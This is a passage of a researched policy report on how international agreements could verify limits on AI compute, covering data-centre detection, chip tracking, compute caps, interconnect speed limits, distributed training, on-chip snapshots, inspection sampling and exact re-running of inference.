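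Outsiders can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the sites Epoch AI had located by 3 December 2026 held 46% of the total AI compute delivered, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten report dates from late 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered. *Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of an Epoch AI analysis from June 2026, gives 26% for the end of March, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% for September, across 86 sites.

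In about a year, researchers using mostly public sources roughly tripled the share they could locate. Many of the sites still missing are probably ones nobody has studied yet. But most sites on the list are in the United States, where permits and company statements are often available, so the progress is weaker evidence of what researchers could find in a country that publishes little.

### From 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 100

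The main signs of a data centre are its power use and waste heat. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt of power for each H100-equivalent.

A site with **100,000 H100-equivalents**, or about 100 megawatts, is hard to miss. Satellite images show cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, and Epoch AI finds that this combination distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. After a newspaper reported Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Permits for diesel generators often give their power capacity, and grid operators announce large new customers. Many builders, suppliers and employees also know about a site of this size.

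The same methods can work in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment. The site needs about two and a half times as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2 in Memphis, now the largest site on Epoch AI's list. Less efficient chips make a site easier to find because they need more power for the same computing speed.

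Outside observers are better at finding a data centre than at counting its chips. Epoch AI's researchers estimated the cooling capacity of a Google data centre in Nebraska from the number and size of its fans, and their estimate almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building. They expect their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site estimated at 100,000 H100-equivalents, that error alone gives a range of about 71,000 to 140,000, so a compute cap would still need inspectors to count chips on site.

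A data centre with **10,000 H100-equivalents**, or 10 megawatts, may cover only 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a bank of towers beside a small building is suspicious. Electricity records would show a steady load day and night, although smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. A site of this size employs fewer people and attracts less publicity than a larger one.

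Much of the evidence for detection at this scale comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. With only four small sites in the sample, a program that could recognise half of all such sites would still miss all four one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's real limit could lie anywhere in that range.

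Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis. The analysis is evidence that sites of that size can be detected, but it does not establish the smallest site that anyone could find, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. The success rate also does not count false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce about a thousand false leads.

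Ordinary air-cooled chillers can cool a data centre of **1,000 H100-equivalents**, or one megawatt. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same equipment, and many also draw power around the clock. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures show the same exterior, and the aircraft need access to the airspace. Between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide are one megawatt or larger. Investigators would probably need a lead from an employee, a building permit or a seller's records to know which to visit.

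A cluster of **100 H100-equivalents** draws 100 kilowatts and fits in a 12-metre container. Its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings, and it uses a normal amount of electricity for a medium-sized business. Outsiders could not single it out from satellite images or power records, and very few people might know about it. Tracking AI chips would not fully solve the problem at this scale either, because anyone can buy high-end gaming processors, and Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 of them have the computing power of 33 H100s.

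Within a year, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could break the proposed bans on training above 10^27 FLOP. In the same time, a site with 1,000 could break the ban at 10^25, and a site with 100 could break the ban at 10^24. Satellites could help enforce the highest limit, at least until developers learn to spread training over many small sites. For the two lower limits, the parties would depend mostly on chip tracking and human sources.

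### Unannounced and hidden sites

Unannounced sites are easiest to find when their owners have not disguised them. An agreement could bring in most of these by requiring declarations at the start. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, chips can keep running if supervision can confirm that their use is safe, which gives states a reason to declare them. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation* expects verification to be straightforward for large data centres because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. For smaller ones, an international agency would oversee each state as it moved its chips into declared facilities.

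An owner who wants to hide a site can weaken the signals observers rely on. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could completely rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They stress that this part of their analysis is very uncertain. Power records are particularly easy to avoid, since a site can generate its own electricity. Vibration and noise sensors can help confirm a suspicion, but they have to be near the site.

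Chip records separately limit how much computing power could be hidden, because nobody can hide more chips than are missing from the records. This limit is loose, since around a million H100-equivalents are unaccounted for. Only two sites on Epoch AI's list have more than that.

How much a hidden site matters also depends on the rule it breaks. A site with 10,000 H100s would put a party already at a cap of one million only 1% over it. At 40% utilisation, the same site could perform 10^26 FLOP in nine and a half months, more than twice the compute that Meta used to pre-train Llama 3 405B. A monitor could tolerate missing one such site when enforcing the cap, but not when enforcing any of the lower training bans.

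Chip tracking would make the search easier over time. If no new chips can reach hidden sites, monitors only have to find those that existed when the agreement began, and those chips will wear out or become obsolete. Tracking would also quickly cover most of the world's compute. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 is larger than the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that all manufacturers had sold before then, so a registry that began with that year's chips would include more than half of the total by December. Each year of delay therefore adds a large number of chips that monitors will have to find later.

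### The case for and against compute caps

The main advantage of a compute cap is that monitors never need to see what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues point out that declarations of ownership are less sensitive than declarations of use, which would include an AI company's models and algorithms. A rival could use a list of data centres to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

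Critics can reply that a cap rations all AI use to restrain a few developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025. Google and Meta have frontier laboratories, but they also use AI chips to select advertisements, recommend videos and improve search results. A cap might stop harmless work first, because frontier developers could outbid hospitals and universities for scarce chips.

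Supporters could respond by setting the cap above current use so that it limits only growth, but this would not spare ordinary users for long. A worldwide cap fixed at the end-of-2025 total would have excluded more than half of the hardware that the world would otherwise have had a year later, even counting only Nvidia's new chips.

A better answer is to let each government divide its own allowance. It could reserve chips for medicine or public services, and foreign monitors would still only need to count the total. This would solve the bidding problem, but officials would have to decide whose work deserved the chips, and some valuable work would still go undone. An international exemption for harmless uses would reduce that loss further, but it would require the same checks on use as the American exemption for recommender systems.

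A cap could also be temporary. Baker and colleagues describe limits on making and acquiring AI hardware as a costly way to gain more time to prepare defences against dangerous AI. That is a reasonable case for a cap if the danger is severe and governments would use the time well. The case is much weaker if governments only want to stop a few very large training runs, because those would still be possible under a cap.

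A chip registry would burden ordinary users far less than a cap on total compute, and governments could start one before deciding whether to impose a cap. They would need the same records to identify which sites could break a narrower rule on training.

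## Can a rule restrict how chips are connected instead of what they run?

Governments that know where AI chips are could let owners keep the chips but limit how the chips are connected. Such a rule is narrower than a compute cap but broader than a ban on large training runs, because it also slows harmless work that needs thousands of chips at once. Monitors would mostly inspect cables and network equipment, so they would learn little about what the chips are computing.

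The best-known version is the fixed set, which allows fast links only within a group of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a looser version, with an adjustable cap on how many chips an owner may link together or on the total capacity of those links. The speed limits in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's essay restrict the combined FLOP/s of a cluster. A density limit would restrict how many chips can run in one area. All these rules assume that a large training run needs chips that are close together or joined by fast links.

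### Why training needs fast links

Developers usually train a large model by giving several groups of chips a full copy of it and having each group process different data. After every step, each group has calculated a small change to every parameter, and the groups average these changes before they continue. Each exchange is therefore about as large as the model itself. For a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each:

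100 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 200 GB, or 1,600 gigabits

1,600 gigabits ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 160 seconds

A training step may take only a few seconds, so groups joined by a 10-gigabit link would spend nearly all their time waiting.

Answering users requires far less traffic. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At 4 bytes a token, serving 1,000 people at once takes:

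1,000 users × 50 tokens per second × 4 bytes = 0.2 MB per second

The same 10-gigabit link could carry about 6,000 times as much. A limit between the two, such as 1 MB per second, would be more than enough for the 1,000 users, but a single exchange of updates would take more than two days.

Data-center chips have much faster links than gaming cards. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) gives speeds of 900 GB per second between H100s and 64 GB per second for a leading gaming card. People could still train large models on gaming cards, though more slowly and at greater cost. The paper suggests that governments could regulate the high-capacity switches that might be needed to connect such cards at high speed.

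### How much a limit could slow training

Scher and Thiergart calculated an example limit from the training of Llama 3 405B. They used groups of 128 H100s, as Meta did for most of the pre-training, and estimated that each training step took 6.2 seconds. With ordinary methods, every group would need to send and receive about 810 GB per step. They then assumed that a developer trying to evade the limit could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress each one by a factor of 100.

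They therefore suggested a limit of 1 megabit per second (0.125 MB per second) in each direction. The table compares this limit with what one group would need.

| Work done by a group of 128 chips | Data rate needed | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Writing answers to users | 0.017 MB/s | Well within it |
| Reading users' text | 0.085 MB/s | Within it |
| Training with rare, compressed exchanges | 13.1 MB/s | About 100 times too much |
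| Ordinary training | 131,000 MB/s | About a million times too much |

Forbidden training would therefore take about 100 times as long as with fast links, even with the better methods, so a three-month run would take about 25 years.

The estimate depends heavily on how long each group can work alone. At the limit, one compressed update would take about 18 hours to send, enough time for a group to complete more than 10,000 training steps. If groups could work alone for that long without harming the model, the penalty would disappear. But in the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite, a model with 150 million parameters trained well with 500 steps between exchanges, while one with 1.1 billion already did slightly worse at 125. Their evidence for 100-fold compression also came from fine-tuning rather than pre-training, and they describe the whole calculation as an illustration.

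A developer could also split the model itself so that each group holds a few layers and passes intermediate results to the next group. This requires less traffic than exchanging updates to the whole model. Scher and Thiergart calculate that with 128 groups, the limit would let such a system process about 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the intermediate results 100-fold would raise this to 1,250, compared with about 2.6 million in Meta's training.

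### What inspectors would check

Scher and Thiergart propose network equipment with a physical switch that sets the maximum speed in and out of a group of chips to either 1 megabit per second or a normal speed, such as 400 gigabits per second. Inspectors would use cameras and random visits to confirm the setting and the number of chips in each group. They would also monitor the supply of approved cables, because someone could tamper with a cable to make it faster than it looks.

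Hidden connections are a harder problem. A small radio transmitter can carry 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone and 500 times the limit. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest enclosing each group in a Faraday cage, a metal screen that blocks radio signals.

Inspectors would learn how many chips a company has, how it arranges them and, from the switch records, how often it uses the fast setting. That is more than they would learn from counting chips for a compute cap, but much less than from examining the work itself. They would not need to see the company's algorithms, data or model parameters.

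The chips themselves could also enforce the groups, and inspectors would then have to check chip settings as well as cables. A 2024 RAND report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, proposed that each chip communicate at high speed only with an approved list of others. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that H100s already have the fast links for such a group but nothing that enforces a slower speed outside it. Ansari rates restrictions inside chips as speculative and limits on outside equipment as achievable in the near term. Scher and Thiergart are more confident about outside equipment and expect such limits to take less than two years.

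Owners could undo limits based on outside equipment just as easily. Harack and colleagues conclude that such limits need comprehensive monitoring, because a few cable changes would restore a large cluster. Scher and Thiergart see some benefit in this, since governments could lift the limit quickly if large training runs became safe. But a state that left the agreement could resume large-scale training almost at once. Restrictions built into the chips would last longer, which may be why *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets among the ways to make exported chips less useful for prohibited purposes.

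The speed limit matters as much as the choice of equipment. Ansari describes a proposal, prompted by a request for comments from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, to allow up to 1 GB per second outside an approved group. Even if this limit applied to a whole group rather than to each chip, it would be 8,000 times looser than Scher and Thiergart's. It would slow ordinary training of Llama 3 405B about 130-fold, but training that exchanges compressed data only rarely would need less than 2% of the permitted speed. A limit designed for ordinary training could therefore look strict but have no effect on a developer who used the newer methods.

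### What the limit would cost legitimate users

A limit of 1 megabit per second without exceptions would make the chips almost useless, because loading Llama 3 405B into a group's memory would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would let owners switch to the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. That would suit a company that runs the same model for weeks, but not one that rents chips by the hour to customers with different models.

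Images, sound and video need far more data than text. Sending a 1 MB image would occupy a group's entire outgoing link for eight seconds. Scher and Thiergart accept that some groups might have to handle only text, while others produced images and video under closer supervision. Groups could still receive images from users if the agreement set a higher limit for incoming data than for outgoing.

The limit could also obstruct scientific work unrelated to AI, such as a climate simulation spread over thousands of chips. Ansari finds no quantitative study of what link speed would prevent frontier training but permit legitimate high-performance computing. Scher and Thiergart's calculation compares training only with text inference, so it does not identify such a speed.

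Large models also make it harder to choose the size of each group. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3 405B does not fit on a server with eight H100s, and Scher and Thiergart think inference may become more efficient in groups of up to about 128 chips. A model that needed more chips than one group contained could hardly run. Larger groups would avoid this problem, but they could also do more training without connecting to chips outside the group.

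That second effect is already significant at 128 chips. At 40% utilisation, a group of 128 H100s would take about seven and a half months to reach the 10^24 FLOP training ban proposed by Scher and colleagues, 23 days to reach their 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training, and more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Groups of 128 are therefore small enough to support a ban that starts at 10^25 FLOP or above, but too large to support one at 10^24. Groups of 16 would be small enough for either ban and could still run Llama 3 405B, though probably less efficiently.

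### Training over the internet

Researchers have been trying to make training work over slow links for reasons unrelated to evading treaties, such as pooling computers that belong to different people. In the most common approach, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends only a heavily compressed version of the accumulated change.

The largest run described by its developers so far used this approach. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could take part, and participants joined and left during the run. Each site completed 30 steps between exchanges and compressed its updates to about 1/146 of their full size.

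The finished model answered 67% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 66%. The comparison is rough, because the newer model did worse on some other tests and the two were trained on different data, but it does show that training over the internet can produce a competent model of this size. An earlier model trained over the internet, the 40-billion-parameter Psyche Consilience, scored 24% on the same test, about what guessing would achieve.

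*Agora* (2026), from Pluralis Research, describes a 40-day training run in which 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They split the model across their machines instead of giving everyone a full copy. The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s would have.

The loss of efficiency looks smaller for Covenant-72B, whose chips spent 94.5% of their time computing (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). But that figure accounts only for time lost to waiting, not for any extra training the model needs because the sites worked from slightly different copies of it.

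Both runs were small by the standards of the proposed bans. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP and Agora's model about 2.6 × 10^22. Covenant-72B reached almost half of the 10^24 FLOP threshold, but Llama 3 405B used 80 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Both runs exceeded 10^22 FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would require monitoring.

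Rahman estimates from a simulation that a well-funded developer could use the method to pass 10^24 FLOP over consumer-grade internet connections while keeping every site within Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Efficiency falls as the number of sites grows, so the cost rises steeply for much larger runs. Nobody has tested the simulation at that scale. Rahman says its assumptions are mostly pessimistic about the method, and the success of Covenant-72B somewhat supports this.

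Rahman recommends tracking chips, encouraging whistleblowers and adding a memory threshold to the cluster rule. The existing rule counts only computing speed, so an owner could choose chips that are slow but have a lot of memory. Memory determines how large a model a site can hold during training. A limit on both speed and memory would force a developer to use a smaller model or divide it between sites, which requires more communication. It would also bring more ordinary owners under the rule, including some who need the memory to run large models.

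These results are a serious problem for any rule that leaves small sites unmonitored, but they do not show that a strictly enforced fixed set would fail. Rahman assumes connections of 100 megabits per second, 100 times faster than Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 megabit per second. At that limit, a site in the Covenant-72B run would have needed more than four hours to send each compressed update of about 2 GB. Its chips could do the 30 steps between updates in less than half an hour, so the run would have taken at least about nine times as long, not counting the time to download other sites' updates.

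The danger is greatest where there are no monitors. Harack and colleagues assume for planning purposes that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss, and conclude that monitoring must cover small data centres.

### Limits on cluster speed and density

A cap on FLOP/s per cluster is easier to evade than a fixed set because it doesn't restrict the connections between clusters. Under *A Narrow Path*'s limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, a company with 100,000 H100s could divide them into ten lawful clusters and train one model across all of them over ordinary connections. Rahman cites a 2025 study in which Sevilla and Troynikov judged it technically feasible to train across 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre.

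Drafters could count clusters that work on the same job as one, as the draft treaty does, but monitors would then have to know what the clusters were running. Counting only clusters with fast links would be easier to check but would exempt training spread across slower links. US Executive Order 14110 had that weakness. Ansari notes that its reporting rule covered only clusters with networks faster than 100 gigabits per second and capacity above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s.

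Density limits face stronger objections. Companies cluster data centres in places such as Northern Virginia because power and internet connections are readily available there, so spreading them out would be expensive. Monitors would also need precise locations to tell neighbouring sites apart, and Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to accept only approximate ones. Distance also hardly slows training methods that communicate rarely, since the delay on a long cable is tiny compared with the time needed to send an update.

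Governments might even want the opposite rule, one that concentrates chips in a few monitored places. Harack and colleagues suggest that better methods for training across many sites could be a reason to do this, because each additional site needs its own inspectors and equipment.

### Reinforcement learning

A fixed set can separate training from inference only while the two produce different traffic. Reinforcement learning, now a common form of post-training, makes them more alike. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer updates the model to make successful ones more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. Rahman thinks reinforcement learning is easier to spread over many sites than pre-training is.

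The groups that generate attempts mostly send out text, just as they would when answering customers. Suppose, for illustration, that generation takes 90% of the computing. One group of 128 H100s could then do all the updating while nine others generated attempts. In a year the updating group could perform about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so all ten could perform 1.6 × 10^25. That is above the threshold of the ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, although no group would have exceeded its link limit.

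The generating groups would need new copies of the model as it improved. Sending a full copy of Llama 3 405B at the permitted speed would take 75 days, but the developer could instead use the fast setting that Scher and Thiergart would allow every 48 hours. The groups would then work from copies up to two days old, which might make learning less efficient.

Scher and Thiergart anticipated a similar problem if developers spent most of their compute on generating artificial training data. Limits on links would not slow that work, and any change to the speed that did would also obstruct ordinary inference. Inspectors could instead require each group to reload the same approved model every time it used the fast setting. They would then have to identify the model as well as check the switch, which would weaken the rule's main advantage, that monitors do not need to know what the chips are running.

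## Can a rule stop large training runs and leave other computing alone?

A compute threshold on training runs lacks that advantage, because monitors cannot tell whether a run stayed below the limit without learning something about what the chips did. But it leaves inference and scientific computing unrestricted. Monitors then have to confirm that a site did only permitted work, without relying on the owner's word or learning how the owner trains its models.

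### How monitors would check a run

Later proposals build on a design that Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, set out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* The developer keeps a full record of each training run, called a transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in the order they were used, and copies of the model saved along the way. The check begins when the developer declares the run by giving monitors a hash of the transcript, a short code calculated from its contents. Monitors cannot read the transcript from the hash. Any later change to the transcript would change the hash, so the developer cannot alter the record without detection.

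The chips then collect evidence of their own. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds some of the model's parameters, which change at every training step. Occasionally, the chip's built-in software would briefly freeze the chip, copy those parameters to storage and keep a hash of the copy where the owner cannot alter it. These snapshots must come at random moments, because otherwise the owner could load a harmless model just before each one.

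Inspectors later choose chips at random and examine them at the data centre or at a neutral site. They check each serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For every hash, the developer must produce a transcript of the training run that produced the corresponding piece of a model. If a piece doesn't match any declared run, that is evidence of a secret run.

Monitors also need to check that a transcript is genuine. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so they repeat a few stretches chosen at random. For each stretch, they start from one saved copy of the model, train it on the same data and compare the result with the next saved copy. They do this on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so only the verdict leaves it. Finally, monitors confirm that the chips' remaining time went to permitted work.

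False transcripts are the weak point, and Shavit left reliable detection of them to later research. A developer might join parts of different runs into one record. Only the joints would be false, and a random sample would probably miss them. The developer might also write "training" code that loads a finished model hidden in the data instead of training one. Baker and colleagues list possible defences, such as requiring random starting values and a random data order, which make it hard to prepare a sequence that leads to a chosen result. Monitors can also test whether each saved copy of the model fits its most recent training data best, as copies from a real run do. Researchers have tried these defences only in limited experiments, and in 2026 Ansari still placed cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms.

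A rule that prohibits only large training runs can also require developers to keep records of small ones. A snapshot does not show how large a run was, so the developer has to keep transcripts for all its training on monitored chips. Each saved copy of a large model can take up terabytes.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip, because one incriminating snapshot is enough. If a fraction f of the chips hold evidence and inspectors choose s chips at random, then:

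chance of finding the violation = 1 − (1 − f)^s

If 1% of the chips hold evidence, 300 inspections have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding it. This probability is almost the same at a site of 10,000 chips as at one of a million, if the fraction is still 1%. But a run of a given size occupies a smaller fraction of a larger site. The table shows the smallest number of H100s that could complete a secret run in a year at 40% utilisation, and how many inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them at a site of 100,000 chips.

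| Size of the secret run | H100s needed for a year | Share of the site | Inspections needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | About 80 | 0.08% | About 3,700 |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 800 | 0.8% | About 370 |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 8,000 | 8% | About 36 |
| 10^27 FLOP | About 80,000 | 80% | 2 |

These figures assume that inspectors choose from a complete list of chips, that the owner cannot erase snapshots or swap chips before the inspectors arrive, and that every chip that took part holds a usable snapshot. Shavit's formula allows for chips that do not. If a chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of recording at least one in a month.

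Snapshots from the permitted part of a run don't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped before exceeding the limit. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach at least twice the limit. To catch every run above 10^25 FLOP, a treaty would have to treat snapshots from 5 × 10^24 FLOP onward as evidence of a violation.

A government could also divide one run among several companies, so that auditing any one of them would reveal little. Inspectors could counter this by treating all the world's chips as a single pool, but that would take many more inspections. In 2023 Shavit considered a future stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of finding a run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take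 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The stock of chips is already larger than the 30 million H100-equivalents in Shavit's calculation. Epoch AI's estimates imply that manufacturers will have sold at least 43 million by the end of 2026, so the same check would need more than 330 inspectors. Lowering the limit to 10^24 FLOP would raise that number to over 3,300, because the number of inspections is inversely proportional to the limit. An agency of that size would be large but not impossible. A harder obstacle is that the chips already in use do not take such snapshots, and owners may be unable to add the feature to many of them.

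### Adding up the computing

Compute accounting does not depend on snapshots. Monitors estimate how much computing a site could have done and subtract the work that the owner has declared and they have checked. If too little remains for a banned run, the site passes. Its usefulness depends on the margin of error. A site with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs this much in a year:

100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP

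Suppose the accounts are accurate to within 4%. The error could then conceal about 5 × 10^25 FLOP a year. That is fifty times a limit of 10^24 FLOP, five times a limit of 10^25, and a twentieth of a limit of 10^27. To rule out a single run of 10^24 FLOP, the accounts would have to be accurate to within 0.08%.

Rough accounting can therefore support only a high threshold, and that threshold must rise with the number of chips one party controls. OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents could perform about 2.1 × 10^28 FLOP a year at the same utilisation. A 4% error would conceal 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP, almost enough for a run at the 10^27 limit. To use this computing, the company would have to divert a little at every site all year and combine the results over long distances, which would be slow and hard to keep secret. Still, errors that seem too small to matter at one site may add up to a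 significant amount across a whole company or country.

The accuracy depends on how monitors measure computing, and Baker and colleagues describe three methods. In one, monitors compare the hours that chips were active with the hours that the declared jobs should have taken. This requires knowing the best utilisation each job could achieve, which ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job, the hardware and the software. An honest developer with inefficient software would be unable to explain its extra hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that monitors could help such developers improve their software.

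Alternatively, monitors can estimate the number of operations from the electricity that the chips use, but power use also depends on the number format, the temperature, the cooling equipment and the age of the chips. Meta reported that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. Training software often repeats calculations to avoid storing the results, so the hardware performs more operations than the model requires.

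A third possibility is to compare each chip's detailed pattern of power use with the pattern its declared job should produce, which could expose a job that differs from its description. Nobody yet knows whether an owner could finish a declared job in fewer hours, keep the same pattern and use the time saved for something else.

Owners could also inflate their declarations. A company might claim to have run the same job twice, or submit a program full of pointless calculations that it never performed. Monitors would have to look for duplicates and examine the code, which increases the risk of exposing the company's secrets.

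Sampling and accounting work better together because they have different weaknesses. Accounting works on existing chips but would miss a small run. Snapshots can expose such a run, but only on chips with trustworthy recording features.

### Telling training from other work

Monitors would have less to check if they could set aside the chips that are not training models. Workload classification tries to identify these chips from outside, using measurements such as power use, network traffic and processor activity. Ansari reports that classifiers using data from cooperative sites have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model.

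Even with that figure, most alarms can be false when training runs are rare. Suppose a site runs 1,000 jobs, ten of which are training runs, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time about both kinds. It would find nine or ten of the training runs but also flag about 50 other jobs, so roughly five in six alarms would be false. A correct alarm would show only that a job was a training run, not that the run was banned. Ansari also finds no systematic tests against owners who disguise training as something else, and notes that accuracy falls when a developer splits a run across several providers.

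Classifying computing jobs can still help monitors decide where to look first. Scher and Thiergart expect classification to be difficult against a determined state if monitors use only measurements such as power. They think it might work if monitors could see the code for a limited time, because monitors could then record the measurements that known jobs produce on the same machines.

The same difficulty affects computing that has nothing to do with AI. Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it was simulating the climate or training a model. He concluded that some chips would have to go without snapshots for the time being, and that the guarantee would cover only the others. Such an exemption would spare scientists from having to comply, but it would also create an obvious place to hide training runs.

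Baker and colleagues propose ways to shrink the exempted group. Scientists could move some work to ordinary processors or, if it is not sensitive, show it to the monitors. Monitors could also check a simulation much as they would check a training run, by recalculating the stretch between two saved states. Implausible claims would also attract suspicion, for example if an AI company said it had spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

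### Where the evidence could come from

Every check so far needs evidence that the owner cannot easily falsify. The table summarises four sources of such evidence. It draws mainly on Baker and colleagues, and also on Ansari for readiness.

| Source | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features inside chips | The code, data and model on each chip | Some features are common, but reliable metering still needs research | The owner has the chip and plenty of time to attack it |
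| Network taps | Data that pass between chips or servers | Taps between servers are easier than taps between chips, which need new hardware | Nobody has a complete method for working out the job from the data |
| Power meters and other sensors | How hard the chips are working, and roughly at what | Meters exist, but precise accounting does not | Small violations fit within the error |
| Staff and intelligence sources | Any violation that enough people know about | Governments could start soon | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |

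**Features inside chips** offer the most complete view. One existing feature, confidential computing, lets a chip run an agreed program on data that the other party cannot read. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it in confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But such features have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official rating. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

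**Network taps** would sit outside the chips, so designers could put security ahead of speed. A complete record from one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds at most, and in a tenth of a second on the fastest links. Taps would therefore have to keep random samples, and monitors would have to work out from those samples whether the cluster ran only the declared program.

Power sensors would reveal much less about a company's methods, so the company would find them easier to accept. But monitors might need a sensor on every chip to get precise accounts, which would mean millions of sensors.

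Large developers need many **staff** to build a frontier model. Meta named 529 contributors to Llama 3, and OpenAI named 287 of its own people for GPT-4. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require many employees to visit the monitors' office regularly, so that a whistleblower would not stand out. A small secret run needs far fewer people than a frontier model, and the number falls as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

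Estimates differ on when the technical tools could be ready. Ansari cites an estimate that metering inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Scher and Thiergart think a secure processor that engineers would attach to existing chips could take less than two years to design and test. They point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology. A government that wanted a training limit at once would have to rely on inspectors, ordinary meters and staff interviews, and would do better to start with a high threshold.

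### Exact re-running

When monitors repeat a calculation on AI chips, the answer usually differs slightly from the original. Computers round after each step, so the result can depend on the order of additions. If a machine keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Monitors therefore have to accept approximate matches, and an owner can exploit that tolerance to run altered software, add undeclared work or hide messages in a model's answers.

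Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested whether these differences are random. He ran models from several developers on rented Nvidia chips with two widely used, unmodified inference programs, mostly on texts of about 10,000 tokens. Repeated runs matched in every bit when they used the same chip model, software, number format, division of work among chips and batch size (the number of requests a chip processes together). Different chips of the same model also gave identical results.

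The exceptions were some models that store their parameters as whole numbers to save memory. One routine for running them added numbers in whatever order they arrived, so the results varied. Running the same model with a different routine removed the problem.

To make exact checks possible, an owner would mainly have to record the batch size at each step, a single number. Monitors could then use the tiny rounding errors to detect a change of chip, software or batch size. They would miss some changes, because when the model was processing input texts longer than about 4,000 tokens, its results were the same at every batch size. Those results could not have shown whether a batch contained an undeclared request.

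Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the results of four kinds of Nvidia chip, so monitors would not need to use or trust those chips. He tested it mostly on separate parts of a model with four billion parameters, and on one complete pass through that model. The demonstration is convincing but small. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that emulating an AI chip costs about 10,000 times as much as using one, so such a program would suit only small samples.

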